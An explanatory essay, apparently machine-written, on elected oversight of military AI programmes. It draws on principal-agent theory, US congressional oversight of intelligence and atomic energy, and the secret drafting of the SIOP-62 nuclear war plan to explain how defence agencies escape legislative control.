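# Elected control of military AI programmes, and how specialised defence agencies escape it

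## What elected control requires, and three ways an agency can escape it

Elected control of the military is the ability of elected leaders and legislators to know what a military or security agency does, set its limits and make it comply. Specialised agencies are harder to control in this way than ordinary regiments and ships. A nuclear weapons laboratory or an electronic spying service employs people who know more about the work than anyone who supervises them, and much of that work is classified. In some countries, such agencies have also had funding that no legislature voted on each year.

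Military artificial intelligence (AI) covers software that sorts intelligence, picks out possible targets, helps plan operations or steers weapons. These programmes share several features that made earlier agencies hard to supervise. The people best placed to judge a system are usually its developers and the office that bought it, and much of the work is secret. The earlier cases are therefore a reasonable guide to what may go wrong, although none matches military AI in every respect.

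Elected control is wider than civilian control, which is the authority of civilian leaders over the armed forces. Civilian control can be intact while the legislature has little control. In the United States, much of the current push on military AI comes from political appointees at the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). These programmes have civilian backing at the top, so the question is mainly how much control Congress has over them.

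### The chain from voters to agency

Elected control works through a chain of delegation that starts with voters. In a parliamentary system, voters elect a legislature, a majority of legislators keeps a cabinet in office, and the cabinet's defence minister directs the armed forces and the agencies that serve them. In the United States, voters choose the President and Congress separately. The President commands the armed forces and appoints a secretary of defense, whom the Senate must confirm, and the secretary directs the agencies. Congress writes the laws that govern those agencies and sets their budgets. An American defence agency therefore answers to both the President and Congress, who may want different things.

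Political scientists call the one who delegates a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. The agent usually knows more about the task, and the principal cannot watch everything. Asya Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a lecture course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes two resulting problems. The first, which economists call moral hazard, is that an agent behaves differently after the agreement is made, as when an insured driver takes less care. The second, adverse selection, arises because people with strong views about policy seek jobs where they can act on them, so an agency may fill up with staff whose preferences differ from the legislature's before anyone has given an order.

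A legislature has several tools for overseeing government agencies. In the United States, an authorisation law permits a programme and can cap its size, forbid certain uses or attach conditions. A separate appropriation law funds it. The Constitution bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time, so every administration has to return to Congress for money. Committees question officials at hearings and can compel them to attend. Laws require departments to send written reports on named subjects, and federal bodies deliver more than 2,000 reports to Congress each year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines how they spend money and whether their programmes work. Inspectors general do similar work from inside the departments. Notification rules require the executive to tell particular committees about certain acts,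 such as a covert operation or a transfer of money between accounts, either beforehand or soon afterwards.

Most of this work is less visible than a televised hearing. *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Loch Johnson, 2003), a paper on how Congress supervises intelligence, cites the political scientist Joel Aberbach's ranking of oversight methods by frequency of use. Contact between committee staff and agency personnel came first, followed by evaluations from Congress's support agencies and then oversight hearings. The tools also depend on one another. An authorisation law can forbid some use of a weapon, but the ban has little force unless auditors or staff can discover a breach and appropriators are willing to cut funding in response.

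### Autonomy and its neighbours

Bureaucratic autonomy is an agency's ability to act on its own preferences when its elected overseers would choose otherwise. An agency can do this without disobeying an order, because its overseers may not know enough to give one. General Douglas MacArthur's disobedience, by contrast, was visible to everyone. He repeatedly contradicted the Truman administration's stated policy on the Korean War, and President Truman used his authority to relieve him of command.

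Officials can use discretion without being autonomous in this sense. Legislators often delegate decisions on purpose because they lack the time and training to write engineering standards or choose between research projects. If a legislature votes a general sum for research and the ministry picks projects that few legislators would have picked, the ministry may still be under elected control. Delegation is lawful if legislators can later learn how officials used their discretion and can take it back. It gradually turns into autonomy when, for example, the agency stops sending reports or sends reports that only it can interpret.

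A different problem arises when the executive bypasses the legislature. In the 1980s Congress passed the Boland Amendments to curb covert action against the Marxist government of Nicaragua. Staff of President Reagan's National Security Council then created a secret organisation, "The Enterprise", to run privately financed covert operations outside the intelligence agencies. Johnson recounts that its architects denied the rumours of its existence in face-to-face meetings with the leaders of the two congressional intelligence committees. A newspaper in the Middle East revealed it in 1986. White House staff, rather than a specialised agency, had bypassed Congress by using money that Congress had not voted, so tighter presidential supervision of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) would not have prevented the affair.

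Real episodes often fall into more than one of these categories. An agency can have a minister's full support, act within a loosely drafted law and still withhold facts that would have changed the legislature's vote. In such cases, it helps to ask who knew what, and which elected body would have decided differently if it had known more.

### Expertise: the amateur before the official

Max Weber, the German sociologist who wrote the classic account of bureaucracy in the early twentieth century, thought that trained officials have a standing advantage over their nominal masters. The politician faces them as a "dilettante" faces an expert. Weber thought this advantage was much the same whether the master was a hereditary monarch, a popularly elected president or a parliament with the power to dismiss ministers. One of his examples was Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose decrees on the abolition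 of serfdom came to little because officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas.

Officials can widen the gap through secrecy. Weber granted that some secrecy is necessary, because armies must hide their most important measures from an enemy and have more to hide as warfare becomes more technical. But he thought that officials' interest in their own power leads them to keep secrets well beyond what the work requires, and he regarded the "official secret" as bureaucracy's own invention. Officials who face a parliament resist its attempts to gather knowledge through its own experts or through interest groups, because a badly informed parliament is weaker.

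Weber did not conclude that experts always prevail over rulers. He observed that being indispensable does not by itself bring power, or slaves would have ruled the societies that depended on their labour. Rulers had also learned to use experts to check one another, by gathering them in councils where each had to put a case in writing and defend it before colleagues. Weber thought a constitutional king could control his officials better than an absolute monarch could, because public criticism gave the constitutional king information that did not come from those officials.

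An overseer is worst placed under an expertise monopoly, where only the agency or its supplier can judge whether the agency's claims are true. The overseers of the National Security Agency came close to this when they approved surveillance they did not understand. Weber also thought that people in business know their own field better than officials do, because their errors cost them money and perhaps the firm, and that a secret is safer in a company's books than in a government file. A ministry that buys a system it cannot test for itself may therefore depend on its contractor as much as the legislature depends on the ministry.

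Members of Congress start with little knowledge of secret fields. Amy Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, reported that only 2 of the 535 members of the 111th Congress, which sat from 2009 to 2011, had worked in an intelligence agency. On the armed services committees, typically a third of the members or more had military experience. Bob Graham, who once chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, estimated that members spent half of their eight-year terms on it learning the basics. Congress itself limited service on the intelligence committees, in the House since 1977 and in the Senate until 2005, although most other committees let members stay and learn. Defenders of the limits say that they stop members from growing too close to the agencies. Zegart finds this unconvincing, since Congress never applied the same logic to the armed services committees. She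 thinks that intelligence wins few votes and that members want to move to committees that do more for their constituents.

Staff who might fill the gap also depend on the agencies for information. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (2013) quotes Mary Sturtevant, then on the committee's staff, as saying in 1992 that classification left them "especially reliant on information provided by the very Community" under review.

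The principal cannot easily avoid this problem by hiring experts with no preferences of their own. *Learning While Governing* (2012), by Sean Gailmard and John Patty, presents a model, summarised in Magazinnik's lectures, in which government cannot match private pay. Someone who spends years mastering a difficult field and then stays in public service must therefore want something else, which in the model is influence over policy. Gailmard and Patty distinguish these "zealots" from "slackers", who come for the salary. Only zealots invest in expertise, and only if their superiors reward them with discretion to use it. The principal can thus have clerks who know little and leave early, or competent officials with strong views, and will choose the officials only when their views are not too far from its own. The model leaves out professional duty, which presumably keeps some capable people in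 post without either motive, but it explains why a legislature cannot abolish discretion and expect the expertise to remain.

### Review: patrols, alarms and secrecy

Legislative review is a legislature's scrutiny of an agency through hearings, reports, notifications, audits and votes on law and money. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, disputes the common complaint that legislators neglect this work and compares two ways of doing it. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of the agency's activities on its own initiative, to find violations and discourage others. Staff read documents, commission studies, visit sites and prepare hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress relies on citizens and organised groups to watch the agency. It gives them access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court, and responds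 when they complain.

McCubbins and Schwartz base their argument on what legislators want. Members of Congress seek re-election, so they like to claim credit and avoid blame. Patrols take up staff time and mostly turn up matters that no constituent cares about. An alarm alerts members to a grievance that somebody does care about, and the group that complains has already done the work of finding the facts. Members will therefore prefer alarms, and a Congress that looks idle may be getting most of the information it needs. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that agencies are much more accountable to Congress than the small number of inspections suggests.

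This argument is persuasive for a department that pays farm subsidies. A farmer knows when a payment hasn't arrived, and a farmers' association can compare complaints, hire a lawyer and call a senator. Secrecy blocks each of these steps. Outsiders cannot read the documents, a person who does not know that an agency has acted against her has nothing to take to court, and no association is likely to form around a programme that nobody outside has heard of. In an interview with Henry Farrell, Zegart contrasted intelligence with other policy fields, where information about agencies is public and many kinds of interest groups analyse it. This is why she called briefings the heart of intelligence oversight.

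Her essay gives a rough measure of the difference. Of 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory, 1,101 (about 4 per cent) were concerned with foreign policy, and intelligence attracts less support than foreign policy in general. Even firms with a direct stake are quieter, because contractors can lobby openly for a fighter aircraft such as the F-22 but can say very little in public about a classified satellite. A count of groups does not measure their influence, and a few well-placed contractors may matter more than hundreds of associations, but contractors have no obvious reason to complain about a programme that pays them.

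Leaks to the press can still expose abuses in a secret field, though often late. According to Johnson's history, newspaper articles in late 1974 alleged that the CIA had spied inside the United States, and government investigators followed up in 1975. They found assassination plots against foreign leaders, illegal mail openings and intelligence files on over a million Americans. They also examined a Federal Bureau of Investigation programme of smear campaigns against dissenters, which had run from 1956 to 1971. The targets had felt its effects throughout, but ordinary complaints had not led to a remedy from Congress.

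Legislators who oversee secret agencies must therefore patrol, and they have to want to. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018), Congress took little interest in the task before the Senate and the House set up permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977. Some members preferred not to know. Johnson reports that when James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, tried in 1973 to give Senator John Stennis a full account of its operations abroad, Stennis stopped him and said, "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know!" Here a leading overseer declined information that the agency's director had offered, so this was not an escape by the agency.

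Evidence on later decades is mixed. Aberbach found that patrols had become more common than alarms in the Congresses he studied, at least in domestic policy, and he linked the change to public distrust of government, which made inspection popular with voters. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* summarises a later study by Elaine Kamarck, who sees Congress growing less willing to patrol but still responding to scandals. On intelligence, Zegart counted 23 hearings by the House Intelligence Committee in 2005, both open and closed, against 77 by Energy and Commerce and 104 by Foreign Affairs. Such counts miss calls and e-mails between staff and, as Zegart acknowledges, plans that officials drop because they foresee a hearing. But it would take a great deal of uncounted activity to make up for a gap that large.

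Willing and powerful overseers can still miss what matters most. In the United States, a strong committee oversaw nuclear weapons but did not see the war plan. Sympathy can also weaken oversight. Aberbach found that most oversight takes place in a setting of general advocacy, by members who support the programmes they review. Such members may ask careful questions about whether a programme is on schedule but never ask whether the country needs it, an omission that matters most when they vote on funding.

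### Money: the offer that leaves nothing over

Refusing money is probably a legislature's strongest power, but legislators need to know what they are refusing. *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), which William Niskanen wrote while at the Institute for Defense Analyses, explains why an agency usually has the advantage in budget negotiations. Niskanen assumed that officials want the largest possible budget, because salary, reputation, power and ease of management all tend to rise with it. He also noted that an agency offers a whole programme in return for a whole budget, rather than selling its output by the unit. This gives it the same bargaining power as a monopolist who tells customers to take everything or nothing. Niskanen named the Department of Defense as a pure example.

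He developed the theory in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), and a small example illustrates it. Let Q be the quantity of some service, such as hours of aerial surveillance. Suppose the legislature values it at 100Q − Q², so that each extra unit is worth a little less than the one before, and each unit costs 60. The net benefit is then 40Q − Q², which is highest at 20 units, where the service is worth 1,600 and costs 1,200, for a gain of 400. A legislature that knew all this would order 20 units.

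Now suppose that only the agency knows the cost, that it also knows how much the legislature values the service, and that it makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Legislators who refuse get no service, so they will accept any package that is worth at least its price to them. The agency seeks the largest budget it can get while still delivering what it promises, which is 2,400 for 40 units. The legislature values 40 units at exactly 2,400, and they cost exactly 2,400 to produce. Output and spending have both doubled, and the net benefit has fallen from 400 to zero.

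The agency produced every unit at the lowest possible cost, so an auditor looking for waste would find none. But it produced too many units, since the last one cost 60 and was worth about 20.

Waste does appear if the service is cheap. With a unit cost of 40, the agency could cover its costs up to 60 units, but the legislature's valuation peaks at 2,500, for 50 units. The agency asks for a budget of 2,500 and spends 2,000 on the service, which leaves 500 for extra staff or anything else it likes. Niskanen warned analysts to expect no help from an agency in this position, since it has no reason to reveal its true costs or even to find out what they are.

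Niskanen expected suppliers to do well too. In a numerical example in his 1968 article, a competitive industry produces 100 units and an agency about 167. Owners of scarce inputs earn a surplus of about 3,472 under the agency, compared with 1,250 under competition, while the consumers' surplus falls from 5,000 to zero. Agencies and suppliers therefore share an interest in promoting demand, and Niskanen mentioned appeals to a military "requirement" that the country must meet regardless of cost. As a remedy, he preferred competition between agencies, and he thought reformers made matters worse by merging bureaus with similar tasks.

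Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, objected that the legislature in Niskanen's model behaves irrationally, because it tells the agency the most it would pay for every quantity and then lets the agency pick. In real budgeting the legislature makes the final choice. Niskanen's explanation was that committees tend to attract members who want more of a service than the full chamber does. Such a committee brings a single proposal to the floor, and the chamber will vote for it if it is even slightly better than nothing. Miller and Moe replied that in this version the committee makes the take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the fault may lie in how the legislature organises itself. They added that studies of budgeting had found appropriations committees rather frugal.

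They argued that legislatures can conceal how much they would pay and can monitor the agency. In the same example, suppose the legislators conceal their valuation and require the agency to quote a price per unit before they decide how many units to buy. If the agency quotes its true cost of 60, they buy 20 units and its budget is 1,200. If it quotes 80, they buy only 10 units and its budget falls to 800. An agency that wants the largest budget now does best by stating its true cost, and the legislature gets the output it wanted.

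Concealing demand does not always lead an agency to quote its true cost. If that cost were 40 per unit, the agency would do slightly better by quoting 50, since it would receive 1,250 for 25 units instead of 1,200 for 30. Legislators would need auditors to catch the difference. The method also requires output that outsiders can count and price, which a research programme or a classified capability seldom offers. In defence, Miller and Moe's remedy is therefore least effective against agencies with the strongest monopoly on expertise.

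Niskanen and his critics both assumed that an agency must ask the legislature for its money. An agency with budget autonomy can count on money or redirect it without a regular, detailed vote of the legislature. It may have an earmarked source of revenue, a fund that carries over between years or broad permission to move sums between accounts. Chile's copper law, for example, funded arms purchases outside the annual vote. Under such an arrangement, the agency does not have to quote a price, and legislators may not debate each year what the money is for.

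### When evasion pays

Scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from such evidence. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes two camps. One expects experts to mislead legislators systematically, so that delegation would amount to abdication. The other points to how much oversight legislators carry out and assumes that it is enough. Neither view can be right for every agency, and research on civil-military relations provides a way to tell which one fits a given case.

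Peter Feaver applied principal-agent theory to soldiers and civilians in *Armed Servants* (2003). In his terms, the military "works" when it does what civilians want and "shirks" when it pursues its own preferences, however hard it works at them. Civilians decide how closely to monitor officers, who decide how to act based on how far their wishes differ from the civilians', how likely they are to be caught and what they expect to happen if they are. In simplified form, officers benefit from evading control when the gain exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty.

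Suppose an agency would gain 10, in whatever units its leaders use, from running a programme its overseers would have stopped. If the chance of detection is 30 per cent and the penalty is 50, the expected penalty is 15, which is more than the agency would gain by evading control. If the penalty falls to 25, the expected penalty is 7.5, and the agency can expect to come out ahead. The table adds two cases.

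| Situation | Gain | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does evasion pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers can look and can punish | 10 | 30% | 50 | 15 | No |
| Overseers can no longer cut the money | 10 | 30% | 25 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Overseers cannot judge what they see | 10 | 15% | 50 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Weak penalty, but agency and overseers want nearly the same thing | 5 | 30% | 25 | 7.5 | No |

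An expertise monopoly lowers the chance of detection, because overseers may have the relevant document in front of them and fail to recognise a breach. Weak review also lowers the chance of detection, because nobody looks, and it can lower the penalty if the committee is too fond of the programme to punish anyone. Budget autonomy mainly lowers the penalty, because a cut in funds is the sanction legislators can most easily impose. It also lowers the chance of detection somewhat, because the agency does not have to explain itself each year to get money.

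The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so the mechanisms weaken deterrence more together than separately. If both the chance of detection and the penalty fall by half, the expected penalty drops from 15 to 3.75, and even a small gain is worth the risk. Better information achieves little on its own. With a penalty of 25, overseers would need a more than 40 per cent chance of detection to deter an agency that stands to gain 10. The legal scholar Brian Feinstein makes a related argument that congressional hearings influence agencies because they carry an implicit threat of legislative sanction.

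None of the three mechanisms changes how much an agency gains by evading its overseers. That depends on how far its preferences differ from theirs, which appointments and recruitment affect more than audits do. In the American system, an agency answers to both the President and Congress, and it can serve one faithfully while evading the other. If the President approves of what an agency is keeping from Congress, the executive will not punish it, and the whole penalty has to come from legislators.

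The numbers are invented, and many officials comply with the law because they regard it as part of the job, not only because they fear punishment. The inequality is more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting what any one official will do.

### How much autonomy is desirable

The agency with the least autonomy is not necessarily the best. Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that civilians should set the ends of policy and let officers exercise independent professional judgement within their own sphere, in return for officers staying out of politics. He called this "objective" control. Under the alternative, "subjective" control, a civilian group remakes the officer corps in its own image, which he thought made the army worse and partisan. In his view, legislators who try to manage technical military questions endanger the professionalism that keeps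 soldiers obedient.

It is hard to say where ends stop and means begin. Whether software may select a target without human approval is partly an engineering question and partly a decision about what a country is prepared to do in war, so officers and legislators each have some claim to decide it. If officers alone decide which questions are technical, they also decide how far their own authority extends.

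Feaver took the opposite view, arguing that civilians have a right to be wrong. An officer may be better at estimating how dangerous an enemy is, but only people who answer to voters can decide how much of that danger the country should accept and what it should give up to reduce it. Experts may warn and object, but they may not quietly substitute their own choice, even a better one. Some military mistakes cannot be undone, however, and a right to be wrong is less attractive when the error may be catastrophic. Feaver's principle also leaves open which civilians hold the right when the President and Congress disagree. And it seems to assume that civilians have the facts, since a mistake that a legislator makes because officials misled her is not really her own.

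Daniel Carpenter described a third way in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a history of American federal departments between 1862 and 1928. Officials in the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture gained freedom to act by earning a reputation for competence among many groups, including farmers, reformers and professional associations. Politicians of both parties then deferred to them, sometimes against their own preferences, because opposing an agency that so many voters trusted was politically risky. The Interior Department never built such broad support, and it gained less freedom.

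Autonomy based on reputation is easier to defend than autonomy based on concealment, although it has its own dangers. The officials Carpenter studied helped to create public demand as well as responding to it, much as Niskanen would have predicted. But people in the countryside could at least tell whether their post had come. A defence agency whose results are secret cannot earn a public reputation in the same way. Its standing with legislators depends heavily on its own briefings, and those who defer to it usually have less evidence of its performance than rural people had of the postal service's.

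## Nuclear weapons in the United States: a powerful committee and an unseen war plan

Between 1946 and 1977, one committee of the United States Congress closely followed the design and production of nuclear weapons. It had its own experts and an unusual legal right to information. But in 1960, military officers in Nebraska wrote the first comprehensive plan for using these weapons, and very few civilians in Congress or the executive branch could check it.

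### A committee with its own experts

Congress at first had almost no part in atomic energy. During the Second World War, officials hid the cost of the atomic bomb in the budgets of several agencies, and four committee chairmen who knew about it approved the requests on behalf of the other members. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes the struggle over atomic energy that followed Hiroshima. The War Department drafted a bill that would have kept atomic energy close to the military. President Truman at first supported the bill but privately withdrew his support, partly because it would have left him little power to dismiss the people in charge. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut wrote an alternative, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act. It created a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to manage atomic energy,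 and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, to oversee the AEC.

Section 15(b) of the Act required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities, and required both houses to send the committee every bill on atomic energy. The committee usually had about 20 staff, when Congress limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks, and it could borrow people and facilities from the AEC. In 1954 Congress also required the Department of Defense to keep the committee informed of its work on atomic energy, and all other agencies to answer the committee's questions on the subject.

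The committee did not use these powers fully at first. In a 1961 study, Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal found it rather passive until late 1949. It gained influence by insisting on information while a decision was still open, so that members could argue about what the AEC should do instead of complaining afterwards. From 1951 the AEC had to submit any proposed exchange of secret data with another country to the committee for 30 days, during which Congress could block it. Later laws applied similar rules to certain contracts and to decisions about what to classify. The possibility of such a block, called a legislative veto, was often enough for the committee to get its way. Legislative vetoes lasted until the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1983.

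The committee gained further influence through money and appointments. The 1946 Act authorised the AEC permanently, so the committee had no regular chance to approve the AEC's programmes. Congress began to require authorisation for new construction in 1954 and extended the requirement to all AEC activities in 1963. The committee's senators also held hearings on nominees to the AEC. In 1958 they agreed to confirm John McCone as AEC chairman only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the agency, and he later sided with them even against the President's budget policy.

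His predecessor, Lewis Strauss, was also a personal adviser to President Eisenhower, and he refused to give the committee some information, saying it would compromise his confidential advice. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico led a long campaign against him, and in 1958 Strauss declined another term. In Feaver's terms, the committee could both detect evasion and punish it.

### Independent of the agency, attached to the programme

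Nearly all the committee's members wanted more nuclear technology. Observers have credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with saving the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, from hostile admirals, and with most of the civilian reactor programme. According to Green and Rosenthal, it pushed a willing but cautious AEC to expand. It disregarded budget ceilings that ruled out projects it wanted, and from 1957 it used authorisation laws to start projects that the executive opposed. Green and Rosenthal thought the country would have spent substantially less on atomic energy if ordinary committees had been in charge.

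Critics came to see the committee as a promoter of what it was meant to oversee. The committee was often stronger than the AEC, so "capture", the usual word for an overseer who serves the agency, does not quite fit. Although it was independent of the AEC and had its own experts, it was not independent of the programme. It was a strong case of the sympathetic oversight that Aberbach described.

Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the United States had, where they were or how the Pentagon bought them. The military then refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where it kept them overseas. In 1971 he joined the Joint Committee, which had the information. The Congressional Research Service reports that he was shocked by how close the committee was to the AEC and the Pentagon. He was particularly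 disturbed by the influence of Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, whose nuclear ships and submarines cost billions of dollars.

The committee had broken the AEC's monopoly on expertise, but it held something close to a monopoly over the rest of Congress. Other bills went through separate House and Senate committees, which often disagreed and so gave members alternatives to compare. On atomic energy, both chambers received the same text from the same committee. Between 1958 and 1977, only four of the annual authorisation bills differed enough between the chambers to need a conference, and members of the committee then sat on both sides. This resembles the case Miller and Moe described, in which the committee makes the take-it-or-leave-it offer. A 1974 White House file at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library records that many members felt inadequately informed, even though the committee published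 numerous unclassified reports.

In the committee's defence, Congress had delegated a great deal of power to it but could still take that power back. The two chambers could also have amended or rejected its bills. They seldom did, perhaps because most members who had a view agreed with the committee. Opinion changed in the 1970s as concern grew about reactor safety, nuclear waste and the spread of weapons to other countries. Critics objected that the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and in 1974 President Ford signed a law that abolished it and divided its work between two new bodies. In 1976 Common Cause, a campaigning group, called the Joint Committee a "huckster" for the nuclear industry. Other committees had been taking over parts of its field, and in January 1977 the House Democrats stripped it of its power. On 5 August both chambers voted to abolish it, and the act reassigning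 its functions (U.S. Congress, 1977) became law on 20 September.

Under the US Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* subchapter, the Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must now keep the ordinary committees with jurisdiction informed. Congress copied the phrase "fully and currently informed" when it created its intelligence committees in the 1970s. Those committees never became as strong as the Joint Committee, which suggests that the wording mattered less than the Joint Committee's early access to decisions and its power over legislation.

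### Who would write the target list

The Strategic Air Command (SAC) operated the air force's long-range bombers and missiles from Offutt Air Force Base, near Omaha in Nebraska. By the late 1950s, commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific also had nuclear weapons, and they planned their attacks separately. An analysis in March 1960 found that SAC was due to strike about half of the scheduled targets and the other commands the rest, with some targets on more than one list. Gerry Miller, who took part in the arguments that followed, conceded in an interview for WGBH's *Rivalry Between Military Branches over Nuclear Targeting* that targeting before 1960 had been highly questionable, particularly in the navy. There was a real case for a single plan, but not necessarily for having SAC write it.

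William Burr (2004), in *The Creation of SIOP-62*, traced the dispute through declassified papers. The air force wanted SAC's commander to draw up the list of targets and the plan for striking them, and argued that whoever did so needed powerful computers nearby. The navy and the marines wanted the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to keep the work. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, made his case to Eisenhower for two hours on 11 August 1960. He warned that the Joint Chiefs would find it very difficult to review target lists and plans that another agency had created.

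Eisenhower sympathised with some of this, but he wanted a fully integrated first strike and sided with his Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates. General Thomas Power, the commander of SAC, also became Director of Strategic Target Planning. His new Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff drew on all the services, but most of its officers came from SAC. Gates had apparently given weight to SAC's computers when deciding who would control the plan, though outsiders had not been able to check SAC's claim about them. Burke's staff investigated in October, after Power's staff had started work, and concluded that SAC used computers for less than 5 per cent of its targeting work and did most of the rest by hand.

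### From general guidance to 1,060 aim points

Civilian guidance for the plan began with Eisenhower's doubts. In November 1958 he heard a briefing on a war in which the United States would drop a weapon on every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. He objected that there was a limit to the devastation people could endure, and later ordered a study of alternatives. The study compared attacks on military targets, attacks on cities and industry, and an "optimum mix" of the two. It concluded that only the mix would let the United States "prevail". His science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, noted in his diary that this meant killing more than a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese. Eisenhower was again troubled, but he approved the concept on 12 February 1960, with at least a 75 per cent assurance of delivering a weapon to each target.

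In August the Joint Chiefs turned this decision into a written targeting policy. An early draft had ranked the kinds of target by importance, but the final version did not. Burr thinks the Chiefs left the ranking to whoever prepared the plan. Power's staff then started with a catalogue of more than 80,000 potential targets. By September 1961 it had selected 3,729 installations as essential and grouped those close together, so that one explosion could destroy several. This produced 1,060 aim points.

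The staff next had to decide how many weapons each aim point needed. The draft policy had called for a 90 per cent chance of severely damaging nuclear forces, and a 90 per cent chance of destroying half of the industrial floor space in urban targets. If each weapon independently has a chance p of doing the required damage, the chance that at least one of n weapons succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and planners add weapons until it reaches the required level. If p is 50 per cent, a requirement of 70 per cent takes two weapons for each target (which give a 75 per cent chance of success), 90 per cent takes four (about 94 per cent) and 99 per cent takes seven (about 99 per cent).

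Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, described the same pattern to Robert McNamara, who succeeded Gates in January 1961. York told him that lowering the requirement from 90 to 70 per cent would halve the force needed, and that raising it to 99 per cent would double it. A seemingly technical setting thus strongly influenced how many bombers and missiles the United States would have to buy.

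Several conventions pushed the numbers higher. The planners counted only blast damage and ignored fire and radiation. They assumed that a weapon that missed its target did no damage, although Burke pointed out that misses "will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) discusses an official history which shows that assurance of delivery averaged 85 per cent, above the 75 per cent minimum, and that radiation from the strikes would have exceeded limits set by the Joint Chiefs. When McNamara asked what the damage criteria would require for a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki, the staff answered three 80-kiloton weapons (a kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT). The United States had destroyed Nagasaki with one 22-kiloton weapon.

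The last step was to schedule every bomber and missile so that they would not destroy one another and early strikes would clear a path through air defences for later ones. The resulting plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for the fiscal year 1962 (SIOP-62), took effect in April 1961. The United States could launch it in retaliation or, if it had warning of a coming Soviet attack, as a first strike. The table distinguishes the alert force, which stood ready for immediate launch, from the whole force, which needed hours of preparation. Burr gives the numbers of weapons and aim points as of April 1961 and takes the yields and deaths from Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983).

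| | Alert force | Whole force |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1,706 | 3,240 |
| Aim points | 725 | 1,060 |
| Aim points in urban-industrial areas | 130 | about 151 |
| Explosive yield in megatons (millions of tons of TNT) | about 2,164 | 7,847 |
| Estimated Soviet and Chinese deaths | 175 million | 285 million |

A separate estimate for the White House was lower. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reproduces figures in which the Joint Chiefs expected the whole force to kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and more than 2 million in Poland. They gave the Soviet deaths as 54 per cent of 217 million people, but 108 million is about half. The two estimates differ by more than 70 million deaths, and the planning staff's estimates were probably too low because they left out mass fires.

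### Who could check the plan

Gates and the Joint Chiefs travelled to Offutt on 1 December 1960 for briefings on the finished plan, and approved it within days. They had set up a liaison group and a working group to follow its preparation, but the Chiefs themselves had only a short time to review months of specialist work.

Kistiakowsky had gone to Offutt the month before, with an assistant and a scientist from the CIA. Power's staff cooperated only because Eisenhower had signed a letter giving his adviser roughly the authority of the Secretary of Defense. Kistiakowsky thought the damage criteria might be creating "overkill" (far more destruction than the purpose required) and an unjustified demand for more weapons. He still advised putting the plan into effect as the best available for the moment. Eisenhower told his naval aide that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", but he had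 less than two months left in office. David Rosenberg argued in his 1983 article "The Origins of Overkill" that Eisenhower had come to believe the plan generated ever larger requirements for forces.

Senior officers also objected to the plan, so it did face the rival experts Weber had recommended. General George Decker, the head of the army, complained that the planners had found a use for every weapon they had, when they should have started from precise objectives. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded in the Pacific, feared that fallout from thousands of American weapons would endanger his own side. General David Shoup of the marines asked whether the United States could leave China out of the attack if China was not fighting. Power reportedly replied that he hoped nobody would think of that, because it would ruin the plan. Shoup then argued in writing that SIOP-62 was inconsistent with policy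 Eisenhower had approved in 1959, under which the United States would strike China only "as necessary".

These critics were right about a good deal, as later revisions showed, but their objections did not delay the plan because it was already complete, the alternative was a return to uncoordinated planning, and changing one part would have disrupted the timing of others. Secrecy also limited the argument to a small group. SIOP-62's planners had created a special category, "Extremely Sensitive Information", to restrict who could see it, and Burr found no mention of the plan in the press before December 1973.

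### What Kennedy and McNamara asked for

McNamara visited Offutt on 4 February 1961, two weeks after the new administration took office. The navy's representative there thought McNamara asked penetrating questions about probability but was weak on the effects of weapons. McNamara considered the damage criteria excessive. He also saw that if planners assigned four weapons to one aim point to ensure one arrived, several might arrive, and the fallout could be "fantastic". He and President Kennedy wanted choices, above all a way to strike Soviet forces without destroying cities at the outset.

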